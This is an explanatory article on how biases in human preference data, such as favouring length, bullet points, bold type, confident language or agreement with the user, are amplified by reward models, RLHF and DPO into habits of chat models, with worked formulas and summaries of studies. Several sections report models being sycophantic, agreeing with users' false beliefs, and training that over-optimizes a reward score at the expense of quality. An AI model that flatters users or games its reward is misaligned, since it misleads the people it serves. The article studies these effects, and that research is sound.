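# Reading flaws in human preference data from the behaviour of trained models

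## How preference data are made and where flaws can enter

Companies train chat models partly on preference data, which record which of two answers a person liked better. This training makes the models more useful, but it also leaves many of them with unwanted habits, such as padding, flattery and heavy use of bullet points. Developers and researchers sometimes treat such a habit as evidence of a bias in the people who compared the answers, in the instructions those people followed, or in the answers they saw.

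When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its launch post said the chatbot was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2022). The post attributed this to bias in the training data ("trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive") and to over-optimization, which means training a model so hard to raise a score that its answers get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure. It cited two earlier papers but gave no measurements from ChatGPT itself, so it is unclear how much of the wordiness each cause explains. The model may also have picked up some of its wordiness from example conversations that OpenAI's trainers wrote, with access to model-written suggestions, before any comparisons took place.

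The remark raises the question of when a trained model's habit is good evidence of a flaw in the feedback behind it, and of which flaw. The answer matters especially to people outside the companies, because they seldom see the feedback. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model came with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer had collected them. In the notes for *Lecture 8* of a course on the book, Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited".

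### One comparison, step by step

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer won. For example, a developer asks a model for the capital of France twice. One answer is just "Paris". The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. (Lambert uses these two answers as a teaching example.) An annotator, a person who compares or rates model answers for training, picks the longer one.

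*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference data, lists the prompt, the candidate answers and the label as what researchers typically observe. They usually can't see the annotator's reason. An annotator may have chosen the fuller answer because the date was useful, or because the answer looked more careful. The label is also relative, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. The strength of the preference tends to be lost too. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which its researchers reduced to a win or loss for training.

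Most paid annotators work under written guidelines on what to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, a sibling model of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate is respectable for such work, but it leaves many close calls, where a mild taste for longer or neater answers can decide the ranking.

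Guidelines also set which aim takes priority when two conflict. When OpenAI collected the InstructGPT training data, it put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers really cared about. An annotator who followed the training instructions exactly would therefore have produced some labels that OpenAI did not ultimately want. Checking annotators more closely would not reveal this flaw, because it lies in the guidelines. According to Lambert, labs normally keep their instructions private, so outsiders can rarely look for such flaws. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions were an exception, and Lambert hosts a recovered copy now that the original is gone.

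Volunteers also supply preference pairs. On compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs, visitors type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote. The site names the models only after the vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, counted more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They caution that the results depend on who chooses to take part and what they ask.

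### What training does with the pairs

To turn choices into a training signal, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people will prefer one answer to the other. The assumption comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. In symbols:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 3 raises that to about 95, and equal scores give 50. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 because, as Lambert shows, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the win probabilities. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers.

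A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a score instead of text. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the developer adjusts it to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the model gives the one-word answer "Paris" a score of 2 and the longer answer a score of 1, but the annotator chose the longer one. The loss is 1.31, whereas it would have been 0.31 if the annotator had chosen "Paris". The larger loss leads to a larger adjustment, which raises the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's. After many thousands of pairs, the model relies on whichever features of the text best predict annotators' choices. The loss does not distinguish features the developer cares about from features that merely tend to accompany them.

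RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. The developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The resulting model, now called the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI ran this stage for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. To limit over-optimization, it subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the SFT model:

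reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that each model gives the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Annotators' tastes therefore affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model's estimate of them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) does not use a separate reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as using the same kind of human data but omitting the last two of RLHF's four steps. DPO scores an answer as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the policy makes the answer than a fixed reference model does, usually the SFT model. It puts the scores of the chosen and rejected answers into the same Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. A researcher who wants to know what DPO rewarded can compute these scores from the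 policy and the reference model.

### Model graders and rubrics

By 2026 people supplied only part of this feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert writes that labels from language models eventually became the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since a human comparison costs roughly one to ten dollars or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the balance of human and model labels used for the latest models. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but more biased. If that is right, some habits of trained models that look like annotators' tastes may come from a grading model instead.

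Developers now also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. Developers can check mathematics and code automatically, and rubrics let them do something similar for tasks with no single right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model judges an answer on each criterion and the developer combines the verdicts into one reward. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others, such as engaging language, leave the grader much discretion.

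*JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has largely moved to rubrics for such tasks. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped conventional reward models, had the policy itself grade answers on rubric-guided data, and needed only a small set of human annotations. Human choices can still shape rubrics, though. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called OpenRubrics that extracts criteria from preference pairs. A bias in the pairs could become a written criterion, which people could at least read.

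### Three places where a flaw can enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps, each with its own probability distribution:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer A, answer B | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, answer A, answer B)

Flaws can enter with the choice of prompts, before annotators compare any responses. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and 45.6% of its prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story, while only 2.6% were closed questions, which are answered from a supplied text. A reward model trained on such a mix sees many prompts that suit a full answer and few that need only one line. This gap would remain even if the annotators judged every pair perfectly.

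Flaws can also enter through the candidate answers. If both answers in every pair have headings, the annotators' choices can't show whether people like headings. A worse problem arises when a feature happens to accompany quality. Suppose a developer takes answers from two models, and the more accurate model also uses more headings. Annotators who care only about accuracy will keep choosing answers with headings, and the reward model may learn to reward headings. This is a response artefact, a regularity in how the candidate answers were produced that happens to line up with the labels.

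The way developers sample answers strongly affects what a model can learn from preference data. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and the pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and the pairs differed in content. A model would therefore have learned different things from the two datasets even if the same people had annotated both.

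Label bias can enter at the last step, the choice itself. It is a systematic tilt in the choices towards a feature the developer did not mean to reward. A possible example is from LMArena, a public site where users vote between answers from unnamed models. Answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often, after Movva and colleagues controlled for length. This suggests that users like formatting, but the votes alone cannot establish it. The figure is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and if the stronger models on LMArena also format more, part of the difference is a response artefact.

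Some labels may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more labels of the same sort would not average it out.

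### The habits, and when they count as flaws

Attempts to read preference data backwards mostly concern a handful of habits:

- Excess length, or verbosity, means answers longer than their content needs, whether through padding, repetition or unrequested detail.
- Hedging means qualifying or withholding claims that the model could make plainly. OpenAI suspected that instructions to reward humility had encouraged it in InstructGPT. Overconfidence is the opposite: doubtful claims in a tone of certainty.
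- Flattery belongs to what researchers call sycophancy, agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert considers it harder to detect and correct than length or formatting, because it reflects human weaknesses that few people would think to cover in guidelines.
- Formatting habits include headings, bullet points, bold type and emoji where a plain paragraph would serve.
- Overused words are words and stock phrases that a model produces far more often than the occasion calls for, like ChatGPT's reminders that it was a language model.

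Users sometimes want most of these traits. Someone following a recipe, for example, wants a numbered list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of detail, which one user values and another finds wordy, and caution, which suits safety-critical questions but irritates people in casual conversation. Tastes also vary between groups of annotators. In the analysis by Movva and colleagues, Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 percentage points, while PRISM's annotators marked down answers that asserted definitive opinions by the same amount. Whether a model that hedges looks well trained therefore depends on which dataset is used to judge it.

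A habit therefore points to a flaw in the feedback only if the feedback rewarded something the developer did not intend. Researchers who have the pairs can measure what the choices favoured. It is harder for outsiders to establish what the developer intended, since the best record is usually a set of guidelines the company has not published.

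## How a small bias in the labels becomes a habit of the model

If annotators slightly prefer bullet points, a model trained on their labels can end up using bullet points in most of its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when a bias in the labels grows in this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They were studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but most of their mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

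### From the reward to the policy

If RLHF could strike the best possible balance between a high reward and a low penalty for moving away from the starting model, or base policy, the result would have a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β measures how hard the developer trains. It is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a penalty of 0.2 means a β of 5. Many papers use β for the penalty strength itself.

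On this account, training reweights answers the base policy could already give. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. After training, it is about 2.7 times as likely as the other if β = 1, and about 148 times as likely if β = 5.

To see what happens to a habit, take a feature such as a bulleted list, and let p be the share of the base policy's answers that have it. Each answer carries the weight exp(βr). Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share by

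Cov(feature, exp(βr)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the answers with the feature and m₀ the average weight of those without it. The covariance is positive when answers with the feature tend to carry more weight than the rest. The feature then spreads, and if the covariance is negative the feature becomes rarer.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the base policy's answers have the feature, and it is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. If the base policy almost never writes an emoji, weak training will hardly change that, even if the annotators strongly preferred emoji. So a model that lacks a habit may still have been trained on labels that favoured it.

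When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

The difference in brackets is the reward gap. Under weak training its sign alone determines whether the habit grows or shrinks.

### From the labels to the reward

The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that annotators choose the first answer. An even split gives log-odds of 0, a 55% preference gives 0.20 and a 90% preference gives 2.20. If the reward model reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, then

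reward gap = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

with P now the probability that annotators choose the answer with the feature.

Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22. That is more than the 0.20 a 55% preference contributes, so the proof may not guarantee a positive gap when the bias is small.

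The equation can also fail when people's preferences are inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which annotators prefer answer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time, and C to B 64% of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The log-odds favoured the feature by an average of 0.32 over the mixed pairs, but the best-fitting reward model penalised it slightly, by 0.07.

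A bias in the labels can reach the policy even if the reward model makes no errors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to favour answers to which a base model gave high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward would preserve that preference. Suppose the reward rises by α for each unit of log-probability. The reweighting formula then raises every base probability to the power 1 + αβ. With αβ = 1, two answers that started at 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. Across many prompts, this would make a model's answers more alike, and it could help explain some stock phrases.

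### A worked example, forwards and backwards

Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers contain a list, and answers with lists win 55% of mixed pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all answers with lists have the same reward, and that all answers without lists share another. The reweighting formula then becomes

odds of a list after training = odds before × (odds of winning a mixed pair)^β

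The odds of a list before training are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, and the odds of a list winning are 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. With β = 5, training multiplies the initial odds by 1.22⁵, or about 2.73. The new odds are 1.17, so about 54% of answers now contain a list. With β = 10, the share reaches about 76%. The annotators' mild preference is the same in both cases, so all of the extra growth comes from harder training.

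An outsider has to infer the bias from the habit. The table shows the share of answers that contain lists after training, which was 30% before training in every case.

| Lists' win rate in mixed pairs | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 32% | 36% | 41% | 54% |
| 55% | 34% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 73% | 54% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

A rise from 30% to 54% fits a 55% win rate with β = 5 and a 60% win rate with β near 2.5 equally well. With other values of β, it also fits annotators who barely cared about lists or who strongly preferred them. We therefore cannot infer the size of the bias from the size of the habit unless we know the training strength. Even if the developer publishes the penalty, it is only a rough guide to that strength, because real training stops before reaching the ideal policy.

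The problem is worse with best-of-N selection, which uses a reward model without training the policy. The developer draws N answers from the base policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this procedure makes a feature more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers, and that a larger N acts much like a larger β. In the example with lists, best-of-4 returns a list whenever at least one of the four drafts has one, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), whether annotators preferred lists 51% or 99% of the time. In practice, scores vary among answers with lists and among answers without them, so the strength of the preference has some effect.

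### When the direction is misleading too

An outsider can usually recover at least the direction of the bias, but Shapira and colleagues describe two ways this can fail.

A feature can win most mixed pairs and still have a negative reward gap, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. For example, nine in ten of the answers that agree with a user might be tactful and each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of mixed pairs overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09. Weak training would therefore make the model agree less, although an auditor who only counted wins would expect it to agree more.

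Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. As β grows, the weights exp(βr) depend more and more on the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose all answers that agree with the user score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and with β = 1 its share of answers rises from 30% to about 37%. With β = 2 the excellent corrections dominate, and the share of agreement falls to about 13%. If a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores instead, weak training can reduce agreement and strong training can increase it.

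### Tests on sycophancy

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and hesitantly suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user doubts the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. The researchers then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

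The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for reward models of about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so greater size did not remove the problem. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so a model's overall rate of sycophancy may combine questions where the reward encourages agreement with a larger number where it discourages it.

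Some of the measured gap may have nothing to do with agreement. Answers written under an instruction to support the user are probably more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts are also uneven in quality. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, so there is no error to correct.

They next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They divided the prompts by sign, sampled new answers from a different model and applied best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of the same model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF) was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

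The same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers, so some agreement between the two results was likely. More usefully, a gap measured on one model's answers predicted the drift in another's. The experiment does not show whether annotators caused the gap, because the researchers did not examine the comparisons used to train the reward models. For that link they rely on earlier work by Sharma and others, who found that people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

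Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or from other models could avoid inheriting annotators' biases, but a later result makes this look less promising. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which judged answers under the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still favoured it. A sycophantic policy could therefore have learned the habit from a grading model, even if no human annotator preferred it.

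### When the annotator also wrote the prompt

Annotators might reward agreement because it seems kind, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Someone whose question assumes something false probably believes it.

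They have not tested the conjecture. If it is right, it matters for sites such as compar:IA and LMArena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. In other datasets, the people who judge the answers did not write the prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took many of its prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and had three to five independent annotators judge each pair of answers. But comparing such a dataset with LMArena would not settle whether the conjecture is right, because the prompts, answers and annotators all differ.

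Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), offers a better comparison. Its 3,603 annotators first judged answers to preset prompts and then wrote their own prompts. A researcher could check whether the same person favours agreement more in the second part. However, everyone did the two parts in the same order, so fatigue or practice could affect the result. The instructions also told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions. Many of the conversations concern values, where agreeing with someone need not be an error, so the researcher would have to pick out prompts that contain a checkable false belief.

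Separating the roles would not help with mistakes that most people share. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three judgments that agree most closely, so a common misconception would pass that filter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the same problem for stress. If difficult working conditions shift many annotators' choices in one direction, the annotators will still agree with each other, and quality checks based on agreement will miss the shift. The effect of stress is a hypothesis that the paper has not yet tested.

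### Experiments with length and formatting

Researchers had measured amplification well before this theory appeared. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length using three preference datasets. In one of them, WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions and preferred the longer one 55.7% of the time, almost the same bias as in the imaginary example about lists. After RLHF, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

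Singhal and colleagues then asked how much of the rise in reward came from length. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. After controlling for length, they found that only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a dataset with synthetic preferences and 53% on one built from votes on technical answers. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from before and after training fell in the same band. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

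The stronger penalty also shows that the size of a model's habit is a poor guide to the size of the bias in its labels. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, which lowers β from 25 to about 8. The average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, although the labels and the reward model were the same. Someone who saw only the two policies might have wrongly concluded that very different groups of annotators had labelled the data.

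The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the trained policy's. Training for length had apparently changed the content too, perhaps by making answers more descriptive, so not all of the added length was padding.

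The length bias that Singhal and colleagues studied was already in their data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) created a bias on purpose, which gives firmer evidence about cause. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was labelled the winner. They trained reward models on this mixture and tested them on 200 similar pairs for each kind of formatting.

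Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the bold version in 57.5% of tests and the version with a list in 51%. When pairs favouring bold made up 0.7% of the data, the figure for bold rose to 88%. The same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised the figure for lists to 77.5%. These figures measure how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much.

The 0.7% figure may not carry over to other datasets, because the researchers had first removed the formatting from the rest of this one. That left the added pairs as practically the only mixed pairs, and the formatted answer won all of them. In a dataset full of lists, with wins on both sides, the same few pairs would probably have had much less effect. The experiment still shows that an auditor should look at mixed pairs separately, since a strong bias in an uncommon feature barely affects statistics for the whole dataset.

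Zhang and colleagues also followed the bias into the policy. With a reward model biased towards both kinds of formatting, best-of-N selection raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They then used the same reward model to train a different starting model that rarely used bold type:

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
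|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO in a single round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The same set of labels led to bold type in 4% or 27% of answers, depending on how the researchers trained the policy. This is partly because the three-round version generated new answers each round and measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In the idealised formula, each round multiplies the weights by exp(βr) again, so three rounds have the same effect as one round with three times the β.

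Comparing two habits in the same model helps only a little with this problem, even though both have gone through the same training. The use of bold type, measured in log-odds, grew about three times as much as the use of lists under one round of DPO, but five times as much under PPO. An outsider could have said which habit grew more, but could not have worked out the ratio between the two biases in the labels.

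Zhang and colleagues also report figures for a public model from RLHFlow, an earlier project that some of them had worked on. This model started from the same SFT model and went through several rounds of DPO. It used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table. Its reward model was trained on more preference data, and even ordinary data can be biased. In a collection of 700,000 pairs from the same project, bold type appeared in 2.4% of the chosen answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones. A reward model trained on that collection preferred the bold version in 95.5% of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

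## Telling whether a habit came from the preference data at all

Zhang and colleagues knew why their reward models favoured bold type because they had planted the bias themselves. Researchers usually start with only the habit, which could have come from preference training, the pretraining text, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or a later stage that uses no preferences.

The first step is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The researcher gives each checkpoint the same prompts, generates answers with the same settings and measures how often the habit appears. By this comparison, preference training accounts for nearly all of the bold type in the PPO model from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but less than half of its lists, because the SFT model already wrote many lists.

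Outsiders can rarely run the full comparison. Many developers of open models publish only a base model, which has had pretraining alone, and a finished chat model, so outsiders can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception and publishes a checkpoint for each stage of its OLMo and Tülu models. OpenAI has published no base version of its ChatGPT models since GPT-4.

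### How "delve" became a test case

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" appeared far more often in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified the words that ChatGPT had probably spread, then investigated why it overused them.

They started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They went through these words from the steepest rise down, setting aside any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. "Delves" rose the most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per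 million words.

OpenAI's training data are secret, so Juzek and Ward searched preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia as similar text. The 21 words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes pretraining text an unlikely source. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from annotators who spoke Nigerian English, where the word is supposedly more common. They compared texts from many national varieties of English and found that the 21 words were not especially common in any of them. But most varieties had only about a million words of text, and "delve" occurred less than once per million words even in PubMed in 2020, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

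To test the remaining explanations, they needed a model with a public base version, and they chose Meta's Llama 2. They measured per-word entropy, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict:

| | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder for the base model to predict than human ones, but much easier for the chat model. The two models share an architecture, so the difference must come from something that happened after pretraining, which could be SFT, RLHF or both. The difference may also reflect features of ChatGPT's style other than the 21 words. Juzek and Ward conclude only that the result is consistent with RLHF playing a role.

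They suspect that rushed annotators used certain words as a quick sign of quality, because spotting a word takes less time than judging the content. In a small online study, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the words, and the result was inconclusive. Readers tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the pair's new experiment with people on the same question.

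### An automated comparison

Juzek and Ward chose their words partly by hand, and only their test on Llama involved a base model. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) automated the search for words and compared human, base-model and chat-model text throughout.

The researchers split each of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in half. They then had models from six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) continue the first half, using both the base version and the instruct version, which is fine-tuned after pretraining. The real second half served as the human baseline.

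From each continuation, the researchers took a window of 50 words at the same relative position and recorded whether a given word occurred in it. They counted forms such as "delve" and "delving" as one word. The fixed window stops long texts from having more chances to include a word, and ignoring repeats stops a few odd abstracts from dominating. The share of windows that contain word w is

ℓ_S(w) = (c_S(w) + ½) / (R + 1)

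where S is the source of the text (human H, base B or instruct I), c_S(w) is the number of windows with the word, and R is the number of abstracts. The added ½ and 1 keep the estimate for a very rare word from being exactly zero.

The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a model M measures how much more often it uses a word than people do:

LAS(w) = ℓ_M(w) − ℓ_H(w)

If the word occurs in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, the score is 0.08. A negative score means the model underuses the word.

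The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) estimates how much of the overuse arose after pretraining:

TPS(w) = min(ℓ_I(w) − ℓ_H(w), ℓ_I(w) − ℓ_B(w)) − max(0, ℓ_B(w) − ℓ_H(w))

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's rate exceeds the human rate by 0.10 and the base model's by 0.08. The score is the smaller of these, 0.08, minus the base model's excess over the human rate, 0.02, which gives 0.06. If the base model's rate were 18%, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08, or −0.06.

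This test is stricter than a simple before-and-after comparison. If the base model already overuses a word, that excess counts against the word twice, once inside the minimum and once in the subtraction. The score is therefore useful for ranking words, but it understates how much fine-tuning increased their use.

Averaged over the six families, the scores for some of the overused words were:

| Word | LAS, instruct models | TPS |
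|---|---|---|
| suggest | 0.093 | not in the top 20 |
| finding | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| furthermore | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| additionally | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| highlight | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| crucial | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Base models overused "suggest" slightly more than instruct models did, with a score of 0.096. Without that comparison, the word could be mistaken for a clear case of annotators' taste, because instruct models overused it more than any other noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Almost all of the overuse of "furthermore" arose after pretraining.

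"Delve" is missing from the top of both rankings because the scores subtract one percentage from another. A word that goes from almost no windows to one in a hundred scores only about 0.01, even though its relative increase is large. Juzek and colleagues suggest that ratios would capture such words better. Even so, their list of overused words included 240 of the 291 words in the longest earlier list.

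Whether fine-tuning made the models' vocabulary more or less human depended on which words the researchers counted. Over all words, the instruct version was closer to human usage than the base version in five of the six families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, it was further away in four of the six.

The Triangulated Preference Shift cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, or establish a cause, as Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) acknowledge in a companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*. Juzek and colleagues propose checking the scores against OLMo's public training data. If "furthermore", for example, were common in the instruction-tuning examples but no more frequent in chosen answers than in rejected ones, annotators would be an unlikely source of the habit.

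Studies of other verbal habits often don't include even a base model for comparison. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a figure of speech that corrects a phrase for effect, as in "not a tool but a partner". It suggests that if preference training can make single words more frequent, it could do the same for a whole construction, but acknowledges that comparing human text with text from instruct models can't settle the cause. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) goes further by tracking the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, through successive checkpoints. As its title indicates, it traces the habit to an earlier stage of training.

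### Hedging and confident language

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced a habit in how models express certainty from the finished model back to the reward model and the labels. They asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate how sure they were, then counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

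One study compared three GPT-3 models, one each from the base, SFT and RLHF stages. The base and SFT models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. Because the SFT model still resembled the base model, the change probably came from RLHF. The study also found a reversal between Llama 2's base and chat versions, but that comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

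Next they tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers expressing certainty 0.82 and answers expressing uncertainty −1.86. This reward model preferred answers with no comment on certainty, although the policy's behaviour alone might suggest that annotators prefer confident language.

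The preference data behind that reward model showed the same order. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Someone who saw only the finished model could have guessed that annotators' taste was involved, but would probably have described that taste wrongly.

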